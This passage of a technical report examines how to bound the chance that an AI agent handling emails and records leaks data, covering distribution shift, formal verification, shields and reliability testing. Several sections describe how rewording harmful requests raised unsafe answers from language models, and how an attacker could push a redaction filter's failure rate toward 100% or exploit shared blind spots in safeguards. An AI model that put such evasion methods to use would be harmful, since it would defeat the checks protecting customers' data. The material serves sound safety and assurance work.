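| Same mix as in the tests | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 0.1% of tasks are of an untested kind (d = 0.001) | 1,001 in a million | 1,001 |
| No case is more than 10 times as common (M = 10) | 10 in a million | 10 |

The first bound rises about a thousandfold because it allows for every untested task being a violation, which is usually far too pessimistic. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tables of data, shows that a similar bound on accuracy is exact only if the whole shift falls on cases the model gets wrong and pushes accuracy in one direction. This pessimism hardly matters for common failures, since a 5% failure rate and a d of 0.1% give a bound of 5.1%, but it makes the bound almost useless for rare ones. Even if the agent never broke its rule on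 tested kinds of task, the company would need d to be at most about one in 100 million to keep the monthly violation probability under 1%. It would have to know that an untested kind of task turns up no more than about once in eight years.

The second bound is much more attractive because multiplying a low violation rate by M keeps it fairly low. But M has to be at least u(x)/t(x) for every case on which the agent might fail. If 0.1% of real tasks are of an untested kind, t(x) is zero for those tasks, so M is infinite and there is no bound. Rare cases are nearly as much of a problem. If a case makes up one in 10 million test tasks, the company needs to see several million real tasks to check that it hasn't become more than ten times as common, and there may be thousands of such cases. Researchers can instead train a network to estimate u(x)/t(x), but the network also makes errors. *Anytime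 PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) includes these errors as a separate term in its analysis.

Emails also rarely repeat word for word, so the company would have to group tasks into kinds, such as "invoice to a supplier", and compare each kind's share of tasks in testing and in use. This is valid only if the agent's violation rate within each kind stays the same. In the earlier example of the departed contractor, carrying out a request that was safe in testing now causes a leak, even though the request's wording and frequency haven't changed. For the inequality to hold, x must include everything that determines whether a violation happens.

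The two bounds can work together. If a share s of tasks is of an untested kind, the agent's violation rate on those is at most r, and no tested case becomes more than M times as common, then:

q ≤ Mp + sr

With M at 10, s at 0.1% and r at 1%, the limit is 20 in a million. A filter that recognises 99% of the unfamiliar tasks and passes them to a clerk achieves the same limit, even if the agent would fail on all the rest, so the company doesn't have to trust the agent for the 1%.

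### Measuring the shift

To measure d, the company could compare its test tasks with a sample of real ones. The standard way, described in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), is to fix a list of categories in advance, count how many tasks from each sample fall into each category, and compute the distance between the two sets of frequencies. With 100 equally common categories and a million tasks in each sample, random variation alone would produce a measured distance of about 0.6% on average, even if nothing had changed. A company that added this to its tested rate would have to allow for more than 5,000 violations a month. The method also misses any change within a category.

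A company can track the system's responses as well as its inputs. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests storing the distribution of a model's responses under each of several conditions, then checking how far it moves over time. The company can measure this movement with total variation or with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. A large movement is worth investigating, but neither measure converts into a violation rate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that a greater distance need not mean a greater risk of catastrophe. For example, if the company doubles its staff, a large share of the recipient names will change, perhaps harmlessly, whereas one new forwarding rule on the mail server would barely change either measure and could leak every file.

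Monitoring can also be slow to detect changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. In one test, 30% of requests fell outside the subjects the classifier was meant to handle, and only 75% of the answers it gave were right. Reweighting the data to match the new mix brought this back to 94%, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of the requests. Another experiment kept the inputs the same and changed which answers were correct. Reweighting can't help there because the mix of inputs hasn't changed. When the change affected 2.5% of cases, monitoring detected it within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

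### Harmless changes of wording

Testers often try only one wording of a request that users will phrase in many ways. Different wordings can't always count as one case in the sums above, because wording can greatly change how a language model responds. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests and had another model, Grok-3, reword each of them 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For Phi-4, a small open-weight model, the estimate was 0.93 in a million with the original wording and 19%, about 200,000 times as high, with "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?"

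That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so the effect isn't typical. The models were also small and answered single questions rather than working as agents. The lowest estimates are the least certain, because the direct check used 10,000 samples per request, too few to confirm a rate below one in a million. The high estimates are more reliable, because ordinary sampling of answers to the most dangerous rewordings soon produced harmful ones.

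Larger models show the effect in a milder form. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each request in its standard wording and as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Averaged over the models, the share of unsafe answers was between 8% and 13% for every version. But depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe answer in at least one other version. Chance doesn't explain this, because no safe answer turned unsafe when the researchers repeated the standard wording five times for two of the models with the randomness setting at zero.

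A tester who samples many requests, using one wording for each, may get the average about right and still have little idea which requests are dangerous. One wording per request is clearly not enough if the estimate is meant to cover the worst case.

Some systems are less sensitive to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 dilemmas about whom or what to deal with first, and found no statistically reliable change when another model paraphrased the questions. The behaviour was common enough to measure easily, so the result doesn't rule out large changes in something that happens once in a million answers. Apparent sensitivity can also come from mistakes by the judge that classifies the answers. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a model appeared to abandon its answer 0.9% of the time under one wording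 of the pushback and 25% to 30% of the time under three others. On inspection, at least half of the apparent abandonments for each model were something else, such as a reply that it had no friends when it was told that its friends disagreed.

### Several possible worlds

For some parts of the environment, nobody can defend a distribution, or even a distance from one, so the company must use an unweighted list of possible behaviours. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such a list for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. They rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked, from having no explicit model, which leaves the assumptions implicit in the training data, to requiring the specification to hold in every possible world. A company can sometimes meet that last standard for a rule on actions, since a filter that removes all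 attachments works the same whoever the customers are.

Suppose two contractors leave the company each month, and the agent keeps sending each of them a personal file about once every 50 days, at random times, until someone updates the directory. If the update always takes an hour, the chance of a violation in a month is about 0.17%. If it takes a day, the chance is 3.9%. By assuming only that every update takes a day or less, the company gets an upper bound of 3.9% without guessing how long a typical update takes. The bound may be loose, since most updates may take only minutes. A log entry for an update that took three days would clearly show that the assumption had failed. An agent that is robust to every delay the company assumed possible has no guarantee for any other delay. *MMLA* (2026) makes the same point about robust methods in general.

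A Bayesian mixture adds a weight to each possibility. This assumes more than the bare list does, but it lets the company include unlikely cases without letting them dominate. Say the company gives a weight of 90% to a delay of an hour, 9% to a day and 1% to a week, where the monthly chance of a violation would be 24%. The weighted average is about 0.75%, inside a 1% limit. A third of that figure comes from the possibility with a weight of only 1%. If its weight were 3%, with 88% on an hour, the average would be 1.2% and the agent would fail. Few companies could say whether 1% or 3% was right. Their weights would look wrong if week-long delays kept turning up, though a possibility they never listed would not show up in the weights at all. (Bayesian bounds that learn the weights from data have a section of their own.)

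### An attacker who chooses the inputs

When an attacker picks the inputs, the risk depends on the largest g(x) among the inputs the attacker can send and on the number of attempts. If the most effective email works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it 500 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. The agent's tested rate of one in a million can't be used to estimate this probability, because the tests may never have included that email.

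The attacker doesn't need special skill. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, someone who could try all five versions of each request would have got unsafe answers to 1.3 to 2.2 times as many requests as someone who used only the standard version. An attacker could also increase the frequency of a case from one in a million test tasks to one in ten, which would require an M of 100,000.

A bound that holds against such an attacker is very valuable because it also covers every careless customer who can send the same inputs. It is hard to establish because someone has to limit g(x) for inputs that nobody has tried. Testers who search for the worst email learn only that the maximum is at least as bad as the one they found, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an attacker may be better at searching than they are. The company can reduce the problem by restricting what outsiders can send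 or how often they can try, but the assumption then fails if an attack comes by another route, such as an altered entry in the customer database.

### Environments that respond to the system

People change their behavior once a system is deployed. Researchers on performative prediction study this for models whose predictions influence what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that they write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with settings θ. A developer's test data usually comes from before deployment, so the system itself may make real cases differ from the tests. Outside causes also affect the data, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) combines both influences, with a weight for how much of the data reflects people's response to the model.

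The records agent could become more dangerous this way without any change to its design. Suppose it prepares 10 misaddressed files per million tasks, and staff who glance at the address catch nine of them, so the violation rate is one in a million. After a few months with few problems, the staff stop looking, and the rate rises to 10 in a million. The tasks may not have changed, in which case a monitor that watches only the tasks would not detect the increase.

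A pilot may also give misleading results. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a system affects the people in a sample, the whole population or both. In the worst case, the sample behaves as the system predicts while the wider population does the opposite. A company might see something like this if it tried the agent on an enthusiastic team that learned to phrase requests clearly, then gave it to everyone else.

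One remedy is to model the response in advance. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) does this for people who change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a classifier. If the predicted response is within total variation distance d of the real one, the best classifier for the prediction has an error rate at most 2d higher than the best possible classifier's. This guarantee helps when errors are common, but it fails for a violation rate of one in a million, for the same reason as the first shift inequality.

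The other remedy is to release the system in stages and measure again at each stage. Each measurement applies to the present stage, and the company has to spend time and put some customers at risk to get it. The company can also rerun its original tests. If a frozen agent scores the same as before while violations in use go up, the environment has changed. The first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require a version of this repeated measurement. Manufacturers must monitor and report their vehicles' performance continuously after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

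## Proving compliance from the system's design

A company can use repeated measurement only on a system that is already at work. Engineers who know a system's design can sometimes calculate the violation probability in advance. Their calculation includes every possible run, even those far too rare to turn up in a test. But it is only as accurate as their description of the system and its environment, and for many AI systems nobody can write a good enough description.

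### A three-state example

Probabilistic model checking starts from a list of the states a system can be in, with the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. A simple agent might have three states: normal, risky and violation. In the normal state, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving to the risky state, perhaps by opening an email with misleading instructions. From the risky state, it has a 2% chance of moving to the violation state, and otherwise it returns to normal. Once it reaches the violation state, it stays there, because the question is whether a violation has ever happened.

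Write Normal(k) for the chance of a violation within k steps when the agent is in the normal state, and Risky(k) for the same chance when it is in the risky state. With no steps left, both are zero. Every other value follows from the values for one step fewer:

Normal(k) = 0.99 × Normal(k − 1) + 0.01 × Risky(k − 1)
Risky(k) = 0.02 + 0.98 × Normal(k − 1)

The 0.02 is the chance of an immediate violation. A computer can fill in the results row by row:

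| Steps left | Risk from normal | Risk from risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 2.02% |
| 50 | 0.97% | 2.93% |

An agent that starts in the normal state therefore has a risk of about 1% over 50 steps. As a rough check, the two moves that lead to a violation can begin at any of 49 points, each time with probability 0.01 × 0.02, which adds up to 0.98%. In the notation introduced earlier, the agent satisfies P≤0.01 [ F≤50 violation ].

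The chance of entering the risky state depends on the environment, because it depends on who sends the agent emails. The company may know only that this chance is between 1% and 3%. The checker can then use whichever value in that range gives the highest risk at each step. That value is always 3%, because the risky state is always worse than the normal one. The risk over 50 steps is then 2.8%, so the agent no longer meets the 1% limit. This figure is an upper bound even if the true chance varies within the range.

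Real systems have far more states. An agent with 40 yes-or-no facts in its memory has about a trillion. Model checkers can store them compactly, but someone still has to define the states and find the probabilities. Nobody has a usable list of states for a language model, whose state includes all the text in its context window.

### Agents with explicit rules

Some designs make compliance much easier to prove. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, programmers write the rules for choosing the next plan based on an explicit store of beliefs and goals. A program called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) can explore every sequence of decisions such an agent could make and check a temporal-logic rule against all of them. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), AJPF checks the same code that the agent will later run, so engineers don't have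 to trust a separate model of it.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied this approach to agents that can't always obey every rule at once. They proved that their agent picks the available plan it believes is most ethical. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes one such agent, ETHAN. A planner suggests plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would break, and the agent ranks the plans by those labels. Model checking showed that the agent chooses a plan that breaks a principle only when the other options are worse. The proof takes the labels as given, so an accident could still happen if the planner failed to detect a pedestrian.

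*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) shows how much can depend on the model of the environment. It studies a robot that should keep humans from walking into a hole, if necessary by getting in their way. The robot's consequence engine simulates each possible action and removes those with worse outcomes for humans. For the model checker, the researchers reduced the scene to a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle and two humans, who each had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole at every turn.

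AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its own destination. It couldn't prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the human. The researchers did prove that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen in. They then exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculated a 71.9% chance that the second human falls and no chance that the first one does.

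In the model, at least one human always survived, and both survived 28% of the time. In an earlier experiment with physical robots, some of them standing in for the humans, the rescuer saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues say the main reason for the difference is that the grid was much cruder than the real arena. On the grid, the robot could reach any square in a single move.

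They got a more general result by removing the grid. They gave the consequence engine four abstract actions and had AJPF try every combination of four bad outcomes for each, which makes 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine chose an action it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same of every other action. This result holds in any environment, but it covers only the engine's choices given its predictions. Fisher wrote in workshop slides that verifying the agent establishes what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does. Yudkowsky had already made the same distinction for Friendly AI.

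*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving the main decisions to a symbolic component so that engineers can verify them. In the records agent, that component could be the mail filter described earlier, which stops any message without a permission code. But if a language model issues the codes after reading consent forms, it can misread a form and cause a leak even if the proof about the filter is correct.

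### Neural networks

Engineers can also verify a neural network itself, though only for a stated region of inputs. If f is the network, X the region and ψ the required property, the verifier must show that ψ(f(x)) is true for every x in X. A typical property is local robustness, which for an image classifier means giving the same label to every image within a small distance of a chosen one.

A verifier calculates bounds on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. For example, a network might take two inputs that each lie between −1 and 1, and its first layer might compute their sum and their difference. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4. But the sum plus the difference is twice the first input, so the true range is −2 to 2. The wider range is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below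 3. A better method called CROWN tracks how each value depends on the original inputs, and here it finds the exact range.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives this example and explains that if the range is still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Fixing a unit as "on" or "off" tightens the range, but n undecided units can produce 2^n cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

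Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The first four networks below come from the competition's benchmarks, and the last comes from Vorobyov and Ilyushin.

| Network | Parameters | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Competition benchmark |
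| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Competition benchmark |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Competition benchmark |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Competition benchmark |
| Network with one very wide hidden layer | 1.07 billion | Memory test, no property proved |

These are the sizes that researchers have attempted, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Language models are transformers, and the transformer benchmark has few layers because larger models were too hard to verify. The billion-parameter test showed that two graphics processors could share the memory needed to compute bounds for one enormous layer. On a much smaller network with more layers, the same memory-saving technique loosened the bounds by up to 792 units. The bounds were still correct, but bounds that loose will rarely prove anything useful.

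For the records agent, a bigger obstacle is specifying the region of inputs the proof should cover. "Every image within this distance" is easy to write as a set of numbers, but "every email that asks for a customer's file" isn't. One of the competition's benchmarks avoids a similar problem for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The benchmark's designers put an image generator in front of the network, so the input is just the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. The verifier can then cover every position in a range. The generator is in effect a world model, and the proof covers only the images it can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway.

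A proof about one pass through a language model would leave most of the agent unverified, because an agent runs its model many times and feeds the results of its actions back in. Engineers who want a guarantee for a whole agent therefore usually leave the model unverified and prove properties of the system around it.

### Shields around the agent

A shield is a program between an agent and its tools that can block or change an action before it takes effect. The mail filter is a simple example. With a shield, engineers can treat the language model as a source of proposals and prove that no proposal on a stated list leads to a violation, regardless of why the model made it.

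Checking each action separately may not be enough. Suppose the agent saves a customer file in a folder that a server copies to an outside partner every midnight. Saving the file breaks no rule about sending, but the shield has no control over the server, so once the file is there it may be too late. Control theorists have a standard procedure for finding such traps, and Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, adapt it to agents built on language models:

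1. Start with every state in which no violation has happened.
2. Remove a state if the agent could make a proposal there to which the shield has no safe response. A response is safe if it keeps the system inside the remaining set whatever the environment does next.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out.

In the example, the procedure first removes the state just before midnight with the file in the folder. It then removes the preceding states one by one, until it reaches the moment when the agent proposes to save the file. The shield must refuse that proposal. From any state that remains, the shield can keep the system safe indefinitely, as long as the assumptions hold.

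A shield that can't tell two situations apart needs one response that is safe in both, and the only such response may be to do nothing. Zhong and Zhu tested this by giving a language model record-keeping tasks behind a shield. In 428 of 450 runs, the model's proposals stayed on the list assumed in the proof. With full information, the shield allowed no violations in those 428 runs, and the agent finished every task. When the researchers hid which storage system was in charge, there were still no violations, but the agent finished none of its tasks. A company that counted only violations could easily mistake the second result for success. The proof doesn't apply to the other 22 runs. At that rate, about 5%, it would not apply to about 50,000 of the records agent's tasks each month.

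### When safeguards fail together

Real shields rely on components that make mistakes, such as a filter that looks for personal data. Adding a second filter helps only if it catches some of what the first one misses. If two filters each miss 1% of forbidden messages and their mistakes are independent, 0.01% of forbidden messages get past both. If they tend to miss the same messages, for instance because neither can read screenshots, up to 1% get past both.

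Suppose the records agent tries to send 100 forbidden messages a month. The chance that at least one gets through is about 1% if the filters are independent, but 63% if they share a blind spot that covers 1% of such messages. The company couldn't learn which figure applied by testing each filter separately, however thoroughly, because those tests don't show how the filters' mistakes overlap.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate an upper bound on the probability of a leak that holds however the tools' mistakes overlap. Engineers first test each tool and take an upper confidence limit on its failure rate, a statistical method covered in the next section. They also write rules for when each tool's output counts as sensitive. For example, a copy of a sensitive file is sensitive, and a merged file is sensitive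 if either original was. Before the agent sends anything, a monitor uses these rules to trace where the data came from and compute the highest probability of a leak consistent with the measured failure rates. The monitor blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit.

In their worked example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with another and sends the result to an outside vendor. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the second has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. A leak happens if the first file is sensitive and redaction fails, or if the second file is sensitive. Assuming independence, the first of these has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is:

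0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

Without that assumption, the worst case is that redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive, which happens 10% of the time, and that this never coincides with a sensitive second file. The bound is then 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%. A company that blocked anything with a risk of 30% or more would send the file under the first calculation and block it under the second.

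The gap is small here, but it can be very large when several safeguards must all fail. Running the same redaction tool twice on the same file is an extreme case. If the tool fails with probability p, the probability that both runs fail is also p, because a tool that misses a name the first time will miss it again. Treating the runs as independent would give p².

A set of n yes-or-no facts has 2^n possible combinations, too many to check exactly during a long task. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks facts only in pairs. It can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it. They tested it on recorded runs of agents that use command lines and other tools, and each check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. On the command-line runs with a risk limit of 20%, the approximation blocked every action whose worst-case risk was over the limit and none that was under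 it. A simulation that assumed independence missed 40% of the actions over the limit. These results show that the approximation is accurate, but not how many real leaks it would prevent, because the researchers generated the tools' failure rates at random and left out the more complicated runs.

Assuming independence can also make a monitor too cautious. When the researchers specified that all the input files tended to be sensitive together, the calculation that assumed independence overestimated the risk. About 39% of the actions it blocked under the 20% limit were within that limit.

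Three problems limit the method. The bound can climb to 100% on long runs in which the agent keeps merging files, even if every tool is very reliable. Agents also write their own scripts, and nobody can describe in advance what each script will do to sensitive data. Finally, the proof assumes that attackers can't influence when the tools fail, which is hard to guarantee for an agent that reads outsiders' emails. If the redaction tool misses 10% of ordinary files because it can't read screenshots, an attacker can raise the failure rate to nearly 100% by asking for screenshots.

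The measured rates also add uncertainty. If ten tools each have an upper limit at 95% confidence, the company can, in the worst case, be only 50% confident that all ten limits are correct. For 95% confidence in the final bound, it would need 99.5% confidence in each tool's limit.

### Adding up the risk over time

Any proof about an agent depends on assumptions that might fail at some point, such as the model staying on its list of proposals. Let ε₁ be the highest chance that an assumption fails at step 1, ε₂ the same for step 2, and so on up to the horizon H. Zhong and Zhu give a simple bound on the total risk:

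P(violation within H steps) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H

The proof rules out a violation if every assumption holds, so a violation can happen only if at least one assumption fails. The chance of a violation is therefore at most the sum of the assumptions' individual chances of failing, whether or not the failures are independent.

With ε at one in 100 million per task, the sum for the records agent grows by one percentage point a month. After 100 months it reaches 100%, and the bound no longer rules anything out. This eventually happens with any fixed ε above zero. A tighter formula wouldn't generally solve this, because if the failures are independent, the true risk also approaches 100%. For example, the three-state agent's risk reaches 63% after about 5,000 steps.

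The sum stays finite only if ε shrinks fast enough. For example, if the monthly risk were 1% in the first month and halved every month after that, the total would never exceed 2%. The company would need a good reason to expect such steady improvement, and attackers who learn from their failures would tend to raise the risk.

The ε values need evidence too. Zhong and Zhu warn against simply copying a failure frequency from one experiment. They also point out that if the engineers left a kind of failure out of the model, its probability is unknown and can't be included in the sum.

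### Whether proof is possible at all

Some objections to formal proof come from mathematics. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Suppose a program runs another program, Q, and emails out the customer table if Q finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether this program leaks could also tell whether Q finishes, and Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can do that for every Q. In *Unprovability of Friendly AI* (2006), Shane Legg argued that nobody could prove a sufficiently powerful AI to be friendly.

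Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers can choose a design that comes with a proof and reject the rest, including some that would have been safe. A model checker always finishes on a system with a finite number of states, like the three-state agent. If the horizon is finite and there are finitely many possible inputs, a checker can in principle run the program on every input for H steps, but the enormous number of inputs makes this hard in practice.

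Legg's argument is stronger against a broad goal like friendliness, which depends on everything a powerful system might do. It matters much less for a mail filter that blocks every message without a permission code, because the proof is about the filter and holds however clever the sender is. A clever sender may still find a way around the filter, but whether one exists depends on the company's network.

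In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, but that the physical world is too complex to model and measure with comparable precision. The experiment with the hole supports this, because the calculation was exact but its survival rates were far from those of the physical robots. Nobody has a model of the human body that could be used to prove that a new molecule is harmless.

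Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and they ask for models that err on the side of caution. That works when engineers know which assumptions are cautious. For example, they could have modeled the robot on the grid as slower than the real one, which would have made any proof of a rescue more believable. For a new molecule or a political campaign, it's often unclear what a cautious model would look like. Dickson's objection therefore seems right about broad claims of safety in the physical world and much weaker for narrow rules about software. The records agent's rule is mostly a narrow rule about software, though no proof about the network would cover an employee who photographs a screen.

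The two sides disagree less about what is possible today. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), to which Dalrymple contributed, sets out research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference. It describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, but concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. It suggests proving properties of the code that AI systems write and of the software that contains those systems.

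Another of its suggestions is to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that engineers can verify. This won't work for everything. Song and colleagues compare the problem to that of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how they recognise their own mother. The records agent's knowledge of which codes count as permission could probably be rewritten as a program, but its sense of whether an email is suspicious probably couldn't.

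AI systems became much better at proof in 2026, when they solved major open problems in mathematics and often wrote their proofs in a form that a checking program such as Lean could verify line by line. Verifying the software around an agent should therefore take far less work. A company could ask an AI to write a new mail filter together with a proof that it never forwards a message without a valid code. The company wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a separate and much simpler program would check the proof. Its engineers would still have to read the theorem carefully, since a correct proof that the filter blocks Word documents doesn't show that it blocks PDFs.

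Better provers don't remove the need for a world model, and they can't prove a false statement. As Song and colleagues note, attackers still routinely get AI systems to misbehave, so it is false that many of these systems never break the rule. If some emails do make the records agent leak data, a prover can at most produce an example of one, and the company still has to find out how often such emails arrive.

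## Estimating the violation rate from tests

To estimate how often the records agent leaks data, testers can draw n tasks at random from the mix they expect in use, run the agent on each in a copy of the company's systems, and count the violations, k. The simplest estimate of the violation rate per task is k/n. If k is zero, this estimate is zero whether the testers ran ten tasks or ten million, so they also need to report an upper limit on the rate, with a confidence level.

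If the tests are independent and the true rate p is small, the chance that all n are clean is about e^(−np), as in the earlier formula for a month's tasks. The 95% upper limit after a clean result is the rate at which such a result would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−np) = 0.05
np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
p ≈ 3/n

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, three million clean tests put the records agent's violation rate at no more than one in a million. A 1% monthly limit requires a rate of one in 100 million. Showing that takes 300 million clean tests, as many tasks as the agent does in 25 years.

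Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a failure, and claim that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. By the same rule, the 95% upper limit on that rate is three per million miles. The claim that it is below one per million has a confidence level of 63%.

A 95% confidence level means that, whatever an agent's true violation rate, the testing procedure will give an upper limit below that rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that a particular agent's rate is below its limit. If every agent on the market had a rate of two in a million, about one in 400 would get through three million tests without a violation, and the limit of one in a million would be wrong for all of them.

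If the tests do turn up violations, the limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have had a 5% chance:

| Violations in the tests | 95% upper limit | Tests needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

A company that insists on a perfect score may reject a good agent. An agent with a true rate of one in 10 million has a 26% chance of at least one violation in three million tests. If the company instead plans 4.7 million tests and accepts up to one violation, the chance of rejecting this agent falls to 8%. (All these limits assume a judge that catches every violation.)

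### Why testing alone falls short

In 1993 two papers argued that engineers can't show very high reliability by testing alone. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, the kind of target engineers set for flight controls. That is about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before it failed, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

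Testing can take far too long even when engineers try to save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

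*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and engineers remove them, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

They also worked out what an observer with no prior opinion about a system should conclude from a clean record. After t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is:

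t / (t + s)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. If we count tasks instead of hours, the records agent needs 99 million clean tests for a 99% chance of a clean month. This is fewer than the earlier figure of 300 million because the formula averages over all the violation rates the agent might have, while 300 million tests are needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below a fixed limit.

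Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough even for the aviation target. Many AI agents can also be tested quickly, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. If a test of the records agent takes a minute, 10,000 copies can finish 300 million tests in three weeks.

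The harder problem is finding 300 million realistic tasks when the company's business produces only 12 million a year. Testers would have to invent most of them, and might get the mix wrong. By 2011, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that doubts about the test setup, and about whatever decides if an answer is right, then matter more than the number of tests. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that nobody can ever show a failure rate below about one in 10,000 or 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

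### Adding evidence about the design

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proved a property of one component or reused a design with a long record. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible violation rate before the tests, then updates those probabilities according to how well each rate predicts the results.

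When the reliability target is very high, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. In one example in Littlewood and Strigini, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The observer can reach that conclusion only if they more or less believed it before testing.

Few engineers could defend a probability for every possible violation rate, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few probabilities they can defend. The method gives the worst result across all priors that fit those probabilities. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early formal treatment.

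Say the company's engineers have proved that the mail filter blocks every message without a valid code, and have reviewed the rest of the network. They are 90% sure that the agent cannot break its rule at all, so that its violation rate is exactly zero. They have no opinion about how bad things are in the other 10% of cases, where the system has a flaw. The agent then completes 3.5 million tests without a violation. Here is what follows for several possible rates:

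| Rate if there is a flaw | Chance a flawed system passes | Chance of a flaw after passing | Monthly violation probability if flawed | Overall monthly violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3% | 0.3% | 63% | 0.21% |
| 1 in 3.8 million | 40% | 4.2% | 23% | 0.98% |
| 1 in 10 million | 70% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.69% |
| 1 in 100 million | 97% | 9.7% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

In the second row, a flawed system has a 39.8% chance of passing, and a flawless one always passes. The chance of a flaw therefore falls from 10% to:

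(0.1 × 0.398) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.398) = 4.2%

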